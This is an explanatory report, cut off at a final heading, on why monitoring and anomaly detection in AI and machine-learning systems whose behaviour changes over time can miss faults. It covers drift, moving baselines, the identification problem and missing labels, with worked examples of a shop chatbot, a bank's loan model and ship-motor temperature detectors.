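# Why monitoring and anomaly detection may miss faults in AI systems whose behaviour changes over time

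## What are monitoring and anomaly detection, and when is an AI system non-stationary?

Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a running system to check that it still works as it should. Engineers monitored websites, databases and networks long before AI came into wide use. A running system produces a steady stream of measurements, called telemetry, such as how long each request took, how many requests failed and how much memory is free. Software checks these measurements and alerts an engineer when one leaves its accepted range. Many of the methods for this come from anomaly detection, which builds a model of normal behaviour, usually from past data, and flags observations that depart from it. Banks use anomaly detection to spot card fraud by comparing the amount, place and time of a purchase with the cardholder's habits.

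The engineer is looking for faults, which are conditions in which the system does not do what it should. In conventional software, a fault usually shows up in the telemetry because the program crashes, slows down or returns an error code. Faults are less likely to show up this way in machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour partly from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, relevance or safety gets worse. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy answers just as quickly as one that quotes the real policy.

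### What engineers measure

Engineers measure a system at several levels. The lowest level is the machines, where they track response times, error counts, load and cost. The second is the inputs, where they check for missing or wrongly formatted values and compare the mix of cases with the mix in the training data. For a chatbot, they might compare the topic, language and length of the messages. The third is the outputs, where they track the share of each kind of prediction or the length of the answers, and often have a second language model grade text responses. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using software tools, they also record the steps, since the final answer can be satisfactory even when an earlier tool call was faulty.

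User reactions (ratings, clicks, repeated questions, copied text) sit above the outputs, and outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient had the disease, sit at the top. Engineers find labels, meaning the right answers or true outcomes for individual cases, only at this top level. Labels often arrive late or never. Sometimes the system's own decision prevents them, as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Without labels, engineers use a proxy, a measurement that stands in for correctness when they can't observe it directly.

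Few organisations monitor every level of an AI system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system slightly differently, into five parts (data preparation, model, agent workflow, serving hardware and application). They found no source that covered all five and only eight that covered four.

### From a measurement to an alert

The usual kind of automatic statistical alert needs a baseline, a distance and a threshold. The baseline is the past data or fixed standard that the monitor compares current behaviour with. The distance measures how much the two differ, and the threshold is the distance beyond which the monitor raises an alert.

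Take an online shop whose chatbot, in an ordinary week, receives 50% of its questions about delivery, 30% about products and 20% about returns. In the first week of January the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d = ½ (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.30|) = 0.10

With a threshold of 0.08, the monitor raises an alert. If the engineers instead use the first week of the previous January as the baseline, when the shares were 42%, 30% and 28%, the distance drops to 0.02. The monitor then raises no alert, even though the customer messages being checked are the same. The engineers can't tell from either result whether the chatbot's answers about returns are correct.

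Real monitors use more refined distances, statistical tests, written rules or trained classifiers, but somebody still has to supply the standard of comparison. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, distinguishes two kinds of standard. A descriptive standard is a model of normal behaviour learned from data, which is how anomaly detection generally works. A prescriptive standard is a statement of what people expect of the system, for instance that it follows a hospital's protocol. The two can conflict from the first day. If a bank's past lending was unfair, a model of normal lending will reproduce the unfairness, so a decision can be normal and still be wrong. Onnes also warns against treating the improbable as anomalous, because the probability of each possibility shrinks as the number of possibilities grows. This matters especially for free text, where almost any particular long answer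 is extremely improbable.

### What it means for a system to change

A process is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time and non-stationary if they change. A system can behave randomly and still be stationary. For example, a language model that words its answer differently on each attempt is stationary if the distribution of possible answers and the distribution of questions do not change.

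Write X for the input, Y for the right answer and Ŷ for the answer that the system gives. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of any of these or in the relations between them, harmful or not. Three cases matter most here:

- Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. More customers ask about returns.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input. The shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, so the same question now has a different correct answer.
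- The system's own behaviour changes when P(Ŷ|X) changes. The same question now gets a different reply.

Engineers also track P(Ŷ), the overall distribution of outputs, and call a shift in it prediction drift. Since P(Ŷ) is the sum of P(Ŷ|x)P(x) over all inputs x, it can shift because the customers changed or because the system did. For a system that gives answers, a fault is a mismatch between the output Ŷ and the correct answer Y. A monitor without labels has access only to X and Ŷ, and concept drift can leave both unchanged.

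The changes have three sources, and all three may affect a deployed system in the same week. The most familiar is the world outside the system, including its users. For example, seasons, prices and laws change, and new groups of customers arrive. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, call this natural drift and contrast it with unnatural drift, which comes from broken data pipelines or mismatched formats.

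The people who build and run an AI system can also change its behaviour. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (Murphy and Underwood, 2025), an article on running machine-learning models, points out that nobody can be sure the "GPT-4o" that answers at 16:18 is the same system as the "GPT-4o" that answers at 18:16. The provider may have shipped a newly trained model, altered the system prompt (the standing instructions included in every conversation) or introduced new safety controls. Changes to the underlying architecture occasionally affect the answers too, even when they shouldn't. A company that rents the model over the internet has no easy way to detect these changes or tell which of them took place.

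Finally, a system can change itself. Some systems keep learning from the cases they handle. Others have a fixed model but store notes from earlier sessions, which affect their later answers. Feedback can also change a system from one version to the next. A recommendation system, for example, determines what people see, which affects what they click, and those clicks become training data for the next version. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes why changes of this kind are hard to monitor. A self-driving car that learns on the road might start to pass closer to pedestrians, or to cut through streets where children play, while still scoring well on the measure its makers chose. The paper lists early detection of such changes as an open problem.

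### Change and fault are separate questions

A change in the measurements and a fault in the system can each occur without the other. The shop's chatbot can illustrate all four combinations.

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurements change** | After Christmas many more customers ask about returns, and the chatbot answers them correctly. An alert here is a false alarm. | A change of data format wipes out the order dates, and the chatbot informs half the customers that their orders do not exist. An alert here is right. |
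| **Measurements do not change** | An ordinary week with ordinary questions and correct answers. Silence is right. | The shop has cut its returns period to 14 days, but the chatbot still promises 30. Questions, response times and ratings look as they always did. Silence here hides the fault. |

Even when an alert coincides with a real problem, engineers still have to find the cause before they know how to respond. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts which customers are about to leave, where the recorded page visits of younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody might have changed a data format without notice, so that the visits still happen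 but aren't recorded. The statistical alert is identical in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from outside the model to tell them apart, such as the campaign calendar, error logs and market news.

### The argument against monitoring

The claim that monitoring fails for changing systems can now be set out in four steps.

1. To detect a fault from telemetry, one has to compare current behaviour with a baseline.
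2. The comparison reveals faults only while the baseline remains a valid picture of correct behaviour.
3. In a non-stationary system the baseline can stop being valid, and nothing need mark the moment when it does.
4. An alert may therefore reflect nothing worse than ordinary change, and silence may cover a fault.

The need for a baseline is hard to dispute. Even Shen and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about monitoring and think it relatively easy to set up once someone has chosen a metric, say that every anomaly detection method requires some specification of what counts as a change or an anomaly. Baselines go out of date at very different rates. The normal share of customer questions about returns may be out of date within a month, but the rule that a chatbot must not reveal one customer's address to another will probably apply for as long as the chatbot is in use.

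Non-stationarity makes a monitor's alerts less informative, by an amount that depends on the system and the measurement. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 90% of the weeks that contain a fault and in 5% of the weeks that do not. An alert then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If ordinary change starts to trigger alerts in 30% of the weeks without a fault, the factor falls to 3. If faults also become harder to detect, so that the monitor raises an alert in only 30% of the weeks that contain one, the factor falls to 1, and whether or not the monitor raises an alert carries no information about faults.

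### Who has made the case

Murphy and Underwood note that engineers usually base an alert on either a plain threshold or a service-level objective, a target such as answering 99.9% of requests within a second. Both need a specific metric and thresholds that stay stable enough to alert on, and Murphy and Underwood doubt that complex models offer either. Their example is response time, which is about the simplest metric. A model that makes insurance decisions from a handful of inputs should respond within a few seconds, but one that summarises hundreds of pages needs time in proportion to their length, and a short but difficult mathematical question may take a very long time. Engineers can set alerts on the infrastructure instead, but those will miss many things that matter.

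Two standard remedies have related problems. One is to replay a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with stored ones. Murphy and Underwood imagine a model that used to answer "two" when asked how many legs humans have. A more careful successor adds that some people have one or none, and the test flags this better answer as a deviation. The other remedy is the canary release, in which engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. Model behaviour depends on what users do, which changes over time, so gathering solid evidence may take longer than the release schedule allows. Several models running at once can also influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline for the comparison.

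This argument rests on engineering experience rather than measurement. Murphy and Underwood offer only one figure, from a 2024 survey of practitioners by the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, in which half of the respondents did not monitor their models' performance in production. They explicitly assume that the main reason is that quality is hard to judge on new queries from real users. A lack of money or skills, or unclear responsibility, could also explain the figure. Naveed and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. Of their 94 sources, 30 report organisational and skill gaps and 31 report trouble tracing a fault to its origin, while nine mention the difficulty of telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise. The related problems of missing labels and badly set thresholds come up in 15 sources each.

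Naveed and colleagues do support the principle of the argument in their review, though, warning that existing baselines and thresholds may no longer represent acceptable behaviour as models, data and policies change. They also found a mismatch between what engineers monitor and what goes wrong. Input drift and prediction drift are among the most frequently monitored properties, yet only two sources monitor concept drift. It is largely unknown how well these monitoring methods work, because 45 of the 78 sources that present a method or tool contain no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production.

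In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation based on three workshops and 87 papers. The study lists setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention. It lists detecting drift and the lack of good reference answers as barriers, meaning known obstacles. Participants asked how to notice that a model has become out of date, and how drift monitoring is affected when engineers act more quickly on what the monitor shows. The study collects practitioners' views and does not test any monitors. It treats monitoring after deployment as necessary despite the difficulties.

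### A strong and a weak reading

Some methods can still detect faults in a system that keeps changing. A server that stops responding is faulty whatever else has changed, and an expert who reads a sample of this week's answers about returns alongside this week's policy will find the 30-day error without any model of past behaviour.

On the weaker reading, no method works without either labels or assumptions about which changes are harmless. An engineer who compares January with the previous January assumes that seasonal patterns repeat. One who ignores input drift assumes that the right answer to each question has stayed the same and that the system handles the new mix of questions as well as it handled the old one. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but telemetry alone may not show when they fail.

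None of the works discussed here defends the strong reading. Murphy and Underwood call their problems unsolved but do not claim that they are unsolvable, and the remedies in the review assume the weak reading. Naveed and colleagues advise engineers to validate thresholds on a later period, to follow up a sample of unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones, and to check every recalibration against task outcomes or expert judgment, because a stable distribution does not show that the model is behaving correctly.

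## Can a detector tell a fault from an ordinary change?

Whoever sets up a detector has to choose a baseline, the past data that it will compare new data with, and decide whether that baseline will ever change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, describes three common types. A fixed baseline stays the same until somebody resets it. A growing baseline keeps its starting date and adds every new observation. A sliding baseline covers a period of constant length, such as the last 20 days, and moves forward each day. Engineers can also use a model as the baseline by training it on past data and measuring how badly it fits new data.

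A detector that compares a system with a fixed baseline eventually flags harmless changes, because the baseline becomes outdated. Updating the baseline as the system changes avoids this, but the baseline then gradually includes the effects of a slow fault, so the fault looks normal.

### Drift in what counts as normal

Many detectors learn what is normal from a training set and then run with an unchanging reference model, according to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting data for machine learning. The model often stays fixed for practical reasons, because to update it, engineers have to gather and label new data, retrain the detector and deploy it again.

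Normal behaviour can change after a detector is trained. *CAShift* (2025) describes this in cloud computing, where operators install small updates all the time. After an update, a healthy system's log entries may no longer resemble the ones the detector learned from. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with a normal case that the detector flags because normal cases have changed since training.

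*RankShift* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can weaken detection. The paper presents a detector that looks for changes in the mix of event categories, and tests it on BGL, a collection of supercomputer logs. It reports the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous period higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the data were split randomly into baseline and test periods, the AUROC was 0.923. When the baseline came from the first half of the record and the test from the second, it was 0.699, so the detector lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. A monitor in live use is always in the second situation, because its baseline can only come from past data. The paper advises engineers to refresh the baseline after sustained benign changes, which is sensible but requires them to know first that the changes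 were benign.

A baseline can also go out of date in a single day. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) describes a newly deployed model that shifted the distribution of scores to a different level. The researchers used an alarm threshold that roughly suited the scores after the change, and they suspect this threshold caused extra false alarms in the data from before the change.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a fault

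Suppose the online shop tracks the percentage of chatbot conversations that are transferred to an employee. The figure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. It also rises by 0.1 points a day, harmlessly, because the shop is adding more complicated products, and customers have more questions about them that an employee should answer. The engineers want an alert when a day's figure is more than 3 points above the baseline.

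With a fixed baseline, the harmless rise alone reaches the 3-point limit after about 30 days, and from then on most days trigger an alert. The first false alarm will probably come sooner, because random variation on top of the rise can push a day over the limit. If the daily fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50% by about day 19.

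So the engineers switch to the mean of the previous 20 days. Those days lie between 1 and 20 days back, or 10.5 days on average, so the baseline trails the current figure by

10.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 points.

This gap stays the same however long the rise continues, so the baseline no longer ages. Now a fault begins. The chatbot's product index stops updating, and each day it fails on a few more questions that it should have answered, which adds another 0.05 points to the transfers. Once the fault has lasted 20 days, the usual gap is

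10.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1.58 points,

and there it remains. After 100 days the fault has moved the metric by 5 points, so one conversation in 20 goes to an employee needlessly. The mean gap is still 1.58 and never reaches the threshold.

Chance will push roughly 3% of days over the threshold without the fault and 8% with it. An engineer who counted alerts over several months might notice the increase, but a slightly faster harmless rise would increase the count in the same way.

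A longer window helps in this example. With a 39-day window, the usual gap is 2 points without the fault and 3 with it. But with a 59-day window, the harmless rise alone reaches 3 points. To choose a good length, the engineers would need to know how fast the harmless change and the fault each develop, and that knowledge would make the detector largely unnecessary.

### What subtracting the trend repairs

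The engineers might try to remove the harmless rise before they look for faults. Suppose they can work out from the product catalogue that the rise should be 0.1 points a day. They subtract that amount and compare what is left with a fixed baseline. The rise no longer causes false alarms, and the fault, at 0.05 points a day, reaches the threshold after about 60 days instead of never.

This works only while the harmless rise stays at 0.1. If the shop adds complicated products more quickly and the harmless rise reaches 0.15, the remainder grows exactly as it would under the fault, and the monitor raises a false alarm after about 60 days. If the harmless rise slows to 0.05 just as the fault begins, the harmless rise and the fault together add up to the expected 0.1, so the remainder stays at zero and the monitor misses the fault.

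Estimating the trend from recent data doesn't solve this either. Suppose the engineers fit a straight line to the last 20 days and use it to forecast the next one. When the fault begins, the forecast is too low for a while, but by no more than about 0.17 points, which is too small to notice against daily fluctuations of 1 point. After about 20 days, the gap disappears because the line's slope now includes the fault's contribution. The plain 20-day mean still left a slightly larger gap than before the fault.

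### The identification problem

If a fault and a permitted change produce the same distribution of measurements, no rule that uses only those measurements can separate them. To see why, write M for everything the monitor has recorded and A for the set of records that make it raise an alert. Then

P(M in A | fault) = P(M in A | permitted change),

because both sides are the probability of the same set under the same distribution. The monitor raises alerts just as often for the harmless change as for the fault, so an alert leaves the odds between them where they were. It makes no difference whether the rule is a simple threshold or a large neural network, and more data of the same kind won't help. Statisticians call this an identification problem, since several explanations fit the data equally well.

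Real cases are usually less extreme, but the same reasoning limits how well a monitor can do in them. For any rule, the probability of an alert under the fault can exceed the probability under the harmless change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of records. This is the same distance used to compare customer questions in the shop example, but summed over all possible records. If the distance is 0.10 and the monitor raises an alert for 5% of harmless changes, it can catch at most 15% of the faults.

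Even a perfect drift detector could not tell a fault from an ordinary change. Hinder and colleagues define an ideal detector as one that, given enough data, is almost certain to determine correctly whether the distribution has changed. Because it detects only change, it would raise an alert for the rush of questions about returns after Christmas as well as for a broken data pipeline.

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call the difficulty of telling drift from anomalies "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and regard it as inherent wherever the two occur together. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, observe that both appear to a detector as departures from the normal pattern it has learned. They add that automatic updating can make the problem worse, because a wrong update may add anomalies to that pattern.

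Whether a detector can tell a fault from an ordinary change depends on what it measures, so adding a measurement can solve the problem. If the shop also records when the chatbot's product index was last updated, the stale index shows up immediately. An engineer may also be able to compare two versions running at the same time instead of comparing the system with its past behaviour. Without such extra information, the detector has to rely on an assumption about how faults differ from harmless changes, for instance in their duration, shape, location or cause.

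### Assuming that faults are short

Tveten and Stakkeland (*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, 2025) encountered this problem while developing a commercial fault detector for the electric motors that drive ships. They had a total of 162 years of measurements from 45 motors on 15 ships. For each motor, they trained a model to predict winding temperature from power, speed, torque and cooling temperatures. They then monitored the residual (measured minus predicted temperature), because a motor that is hotter than expected for its workload may be about to fail.

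On several ships the residuals suddenly shifted. In one example, they had varied around 0 and then settled around −7. Nothing was broken, but a maintenance job had changed how the motors were cooled. The correct temperature for a given workload was now lower, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

The shift matters because the detector starts to accumulate evidence of a fault only when the residual exceeds 15 degrees. A hot spot that adds 20 degrees would normally count, but after the shift it produces a residual of only 13 and doesn't. If cooling became less effective instead, a harmless fluctuation of 10 degrees would appear as 17 and count as evidence of a fault.

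Tveten and Stakkeland separate faults from drift by how long each lasts. The one real motor overheating event they analysed took about two hours from onset to failure. They count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. They therefore estimate the current offset from past residuals, leaving out the most recent four hours, and subtract it. A fault that destroys the motor in two hours never enters the estimate, so the correction can't hide it. In one version, the estimate is a running average in which a reading's weight halves every eight hours.

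To test this, they inserted about 1,000 simulated overheating events into the real data in each of three scenarios: one with the actual downward shifts, one with the same shifts turned upwards, and one with no shifts. They compared the detector with the running-average correction, the same detector without it, and an ordinary alarm that goes off at 130°C.

| Scenario | Method | False alarms | Faults caught | Median warning before failure |
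|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward shift | No correction | 189 | 93.6% | 49 min |
| | Running average | 4 | 89.5% | 42 min |
| | 130°C alarm | 1 | 100% | 15 min |
| No shift | No correction | 13 | 93.3% | 49 min |
| | Running average | 4 | 94.2% | 49 min |
| | 130°C alarm | 0 | 100% | 15 min |
| Downward shift | No correction | 4 | 93.1% | 48 min |
| | Running average | 4 | 97.0% | 56 min |
| | 130°C alarm | 0 | 100% | 15 min |

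The correction removed nearly all the false alarms after an upward shift and helped the detector find more faults after a downward one. But after an upward shift it also reduced the share of faults caught, presumably because the uncorrected residuals were already too high, so a smaller increase was enough to set off the alarm. The 130°C alarm caught every fault, since the simulated motors always failed at 145°C regardless of cooling, but it gave much less warning. Tveten and Stakkeland point out that nobody could have set the limit as low as 130°C without detailed knowledge of the motors' history.

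These results are good evidence that an assumption about duration can work when engineers know how the equipment fails. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of fault, because all the simulated events followed the pattern of a single real one, with the temperature at one sensor rising by 0.62 degrees a minute. If a cooling duct clogged over two weeks, the slow rise in temperature would look like drift, and the correction would subtract most of it. The assumption is also hard to apply to a chatbot, where a fault such as an out-of-date returns policy can last for months.

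### Assuming that normal behaviour repeats itself

Park and colleagues rely on repetition instead. Their program, AnDri, cuts a series of measurements into short stretches and groups those that look alike and lie close together in time. The average of each group becomes a normal pattern. A pattern is active only while enough of the recent stretches match it, and the anomaly score of a new stretch is its distance from the nearest active pattern. When no pattern is active, AnDri searches the recent data for a new group. If it finds one that is large enough and different enough from the known patterns, it adds the group's average to the normal patterns. Otherwise it gives the new stretch the highest anomaly score.

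This approach suits behaviour that is common for a short time but rare overall. Park and colleagues give the example of rainfall in Wabush, Canada, where one pattern occurs often in summer but seldom in the full record. A method that counts how often each pattern occurs across the full record flags this rain as anomalous, even though it returns every year.

AnDri was tested against eight other methods on six datasets. The table gives the AUROC of five methods on two of the datasets, hourly traffic on Californian highways and measurements from an internet company's servers.

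| Method | What it treats as normal | Traffic | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormA (sees the whole record before it scores) | Patterns that are frequent over the whole record | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| SAND | Patterns learned batch by batch, with weights that adjust gradually | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DIVAD | Features that stay the same while conditions change | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| CANDI | What a trained detector accepts, plus deviations that look like its false alarms | 0.64 | 0.91 |
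| AnDri | Patterns that are frequent in a recent period | 0.82 | 0.89 |

An assumption that suits one dataset can fail on another. DIVAD did well on the server data but worse than guessing on the traffic data. DIVAD and CANDI are weak on series with a single measurement because, according to Park and colleagues, both methods use relations between several measurements.

AnDri had the best AUROC of any real-time method on all four datasets that track a single measurement, but its best F1 score on the traffic data averaged only 0.38, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.38 means at least one of those shares is 38% or lower.

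The assumption can fail when the minimum size of a new group is too small or too large. With a small minimum, AnDri classified short spells of abnormal rain as normal at a weather station with frequent heavy rainfall. With a large one, it tends to flag short-lived normal patterns as anomalies. Even with a suitable minimum, the first appearances of a new normal pattern get high anomaly scores, because AnDri needs several examples before it classifies the pattern as normal. Waiting a little before reporting reduces these false alarms but delays the alert.

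The test scores on the rainfall and traffic datasets also provide little evidence about fault detection, because they measure agreement with somebody's definition of normal. The rainfall labels come from a rule that compares each day's rain with regional and seasonal averages over the past 10 to 30 years, and the traffic labels come from deviations from the usual patterns for weekdays, weekends, holidays and seasons. Heavy rain, for example, doesn't mean that anything has broken. Repeated faults would be a particular danger for AnDri, because if a system makes the same mistake every day, its measurements may form the kind of recent, compact group that AnDri adds to its normal patterns.

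### Assuming a shape

Mou and colleagues assume that a harmless change fits in with what came before it. Their program, MORA, reconstructs the latest short stretch of data twice, once from that stretch alone and once from a longer history that includes it. Write S_local and S_context for the two reconstruction errors. The anomaly score is then

S = S_local − γ · max(S_local − S_context, 0),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. If the local error is 8, the error with context is 2 and γ is 0.5, the score drops from 8 to 5. The longer history can reduce the score but never increase it.

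Mou and colleagues report that MORA handled drift well on four benchmarks and remained sensitive to real anomalies. They also warn that trusting the context too much can mask an anomaly, so they reduce the score only partly. The assumption suits sudden faults against a background of gradual change. It offers little protection against the chatbot's stale index, because that fault grows smoothly and fits its own recent history as well as the harmless rise does.

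*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) studies a statistical problem in which a critical change and a harmless "nuisance" change each occur at their own unknown time. The aim is to detect the critical change quickly while ignoring the other. The identification problem limits this approach too, because it can work only if the two changes affect the distribution differently and engineers can describe the difference in advance.

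### Assuming a location

In a network with many sensors, the location of a change can help explain it. In a water network, for example, hot weather or a public holiday alters demand across a whole town, whereas a leak mainly lowers the pressure nearby. In *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions on how pressure changes spread, the effect of a leak shrinks exponentially with the number of pipes between the leak and the sensor.

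In Vaquet and colleagues' model of a water network, the pressure at a junction depends on the sum D + A, where D is the water customers take there and A is the water that leaks out. A new laundry that drew as much water as a leak at the same junction would therefore produce the same pressures, which is a clear case of the identification problem. They get around this by assuming that customers' demand averages out over longer periods, so that a lasting change points to a leak.

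Vaquet and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated network modelled on part of Limassol in Cyprus, with 29 pressure sensors. They gave the programs the start time of each leak, so the programs had to find only its location. The best method picked a sensor on average 5.1 steps from the leak, compared with 29.8 for a random choice. In the same network, the best method for finding broken sensors reached a recall of 0.99, meaning it found nearly all of them. In a simulated electricity grid, the best recall was only 0.67. They had expected this because each point in the grid stood for a single household, while each point in the water network stood for several. Individual customers' habits therefore averaged out less in the grid, which made the assumption less accurate.

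### Assuming a cause

Engineers often know about events that could explain a change, such as a new release. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which researchers installed a planned software update on the back-end of a parking system. Before the update, the processor load of one service averaged about 0.45 and stayed between 0.22 and 0.52. Afterwards it swung between zero, when the service was idle, and almost 1, when the processor was at its limit. All three drift detectors exceeded their thresholds, and about ten minutes after the update the combined system raised a drift alarm, which recommends retraining.

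The researchers required all three detectors to agree to avoid false alarms, but agreement shows only that the data changed. The update changed the scheduling logic, so the developers may have intended the new pattern. However, a service that alternates between idleness and overload might equally be malfunctioning. An engineer can use the release log to explain when the change began, but not to tell whether it is a fault, because updates are also a common source of faults. To decide, the engineer has to know what the update should have done to the processor load. If the update had introduced a fault, retraining on the new data would have made the fault part of the baseline.

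## Which faults stay invisible until the right answers are known?

The update to the parking system changed the processor load, so the engineers knew to investigate. But a fault doesn't change any measurement when the right answers change (concept drift) while the inputs and the system stay the same. A short proof shows that no monitor can detect such a fault from inputs and outputs alone.

### The proof

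Call a model frozen if it neither learns nor receives updates while in use. A frozen model f turns each input into an output, Ŷ = f(X). A monitor without labels can record as many inputs and outputs as it likes and calculate any statistic T from them, such as an average score, a distance from a baseline or the verdict of a neural network:

T = T(X₁, …, Xₙ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ)).

Because f is fixed, T depends only on the inputs. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, T has exactly the same distribution before and after the change. The monitor is therefore just as likely to raise an alert when the model is wrong in 60% of cases as when it is wrong in 1%.

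Here P(X) must describe the whole sequence of inputs, including their order and timing. The proof also covers a language model whose wording varies at random, because the distribution of the records is then P(X) · P(Ŷ|X), and neither factor contains the right answer Y. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, a preprint on monitoring credit and fraud models, Solozobov (2026) gives the argument for frozen models in words and calls the result an irreducible blind spot.

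Comparing the predictions of several models doesn't reveal concept drift if all the models are frozen and the inputs keep their distribution, because the amount of disagreement then depends only on the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion preprint, suggests this comparison and rates it as moderately able to reveal concept drift. A newer model might disagree with the old one because engineers trained it on recent outcomes, but then those outcomes, used as labels, would have revealed the drift.

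The proof doesn't cover measurements that depend on the right answer in some other way. If the chatbot promises a customer 30 days to return an item and the shop refuses the return on day 20, the customer may complain. The complaint contains information about Y, so it works like a late and partial label. Complaints are also ambiguous, since their number can rise because of a policy change, the season or a shortage of staff.

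### A lender in a downturn

Suppose a bank's model approves 1,000 loan applicants and predicts that 5% of them will default. The bank earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. Then the economy worsens, and people with the same incomes, debts and credit histories as before become twice as likely to default.

| | Before the downturn | After the downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' incomes, debts and credit histories | Usual mix | Same mix |
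| Average predicted risk of default | 5% | 5% |
| Approved loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eventual defaults | 50 | 100 |
| Eventual result for the bank | $270,000 profit | $60,000 loss |

A label-free monitor can use only the first three rows, and they are identical. The model still predicts a 5% risk because it calculates that figure from the application forms.

One batch of loans with known outcomes is enough to make the fault obvious. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults in 1,000 loans should vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 100 defaults are very unlikely to be chance. Without the outcomes, even a million loans would provide no evidence of the fault.

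### How long the right answers take

Solozobov gives typical label delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud, because banks have to wait for disputes and investigations, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, because loans have to mature. Reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. Solozobov gives these ranges as background in the preprint and does not measure them.

If the bank approves 1,000 loans a month, it will approve between 12,000 and 36,000 before it knows the full outcome of the first month's loans. If 10% of those loans default instead of the expected 5%, the bank will already have approved 600 to 1,800 more bad loans than it expected.

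In practice the bank would notice something sooner, because some borrowers miss payments within months. But these early labels are a skewed sample, because a default can become known in the first year and a full repayment only at the end of the loan. The bank can estimate the final number of defaults from the early ones if it knows how defaults are usually spread over the life of a loan. According to the companion preprint, this works only while that pattern stays the same. A downturn might well make borrowers default earlier than usual, and the bank would then overestimate the final number.

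A bank could learn whether refused applicants would have repaid by granting loans to a randomly chosen group. Mougan Navarro (2025) mentions this option in the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* and warns of the financial cost and social harm.

Late labels can also mislead because they reflect past conditions. A default recorded today may come from a loan approved three years ago. If the economy has recovered since then, the bank may respond to the defaults by refusing people who would now repay.

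In the companion preprint, Solozobov gives labelled evidence a freshness score of exp(−0.02t), where t is its age in days. The score falls to 0.55 after 30 days and 0.05 after 150. This quantifies the intuition that a model's last test result loses value with age, but the decay rate was chosen for fraud detection and not derived from how fast fraud changes.

The chatbot's outdated returns policy, by contrast, stays invisible only until somebody checks the answers against the current policy. A bank can't look up whether a borrower will repay, so it always has to wait to find out.

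### When the change leaves a trace in the inputs

The proof requires P(X) to stay exactly the same, but in many real cases it will change. Whether it does depends partly on the direction of causation. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes problems in which the features determine the answer from those in which the answer determines the features. Medical diagnosis is of the second kind, because a disease causes symptoms.

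Suppose 90% of people with a certain disease have a fever, compared with 10% of people without it. If 5% of patients have the disease, the share with a fever is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%.

If the disease spreads to 10% of patients, the share rises to 18%. The probability that a patient with a fever has the disease rises from 32% to 50%, so this is concept drift, just as in the loan example. But here the inputs change as well, and a monitor that tracks fevers can detect it. A hospital that knew that the 90% and the 10% had stayed the same could even calculate the new rate of disease from the fevers alone:

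(0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%.

Without that knowledge, the identification problem returns. If a different, harmless infection raised the fever rate among people without the disease from 10% to 14.2%, the overall fever rate would also be 18%, while the share of people with the disease stayed at 5%.

P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change together for other reasons. A sensor that starts to read two units too high shifts all the inputs and changes which answer goes with which reading. Souza and colleagues see no reason to believe an earlier review's claim that such combined changes are rare, but they don't count how often combined or separate changes occur. A real downturn would probably also alter the mix of loan applicants, for instance by reducing their incomes. So the proof describes a limiting case, and concept drift will often leave some trace in the inputs. But the size of that trace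 isn't a reliable guide to the damage, since a recession that changed the application forms slightly could still double the defaults.

### When the model has changed as well

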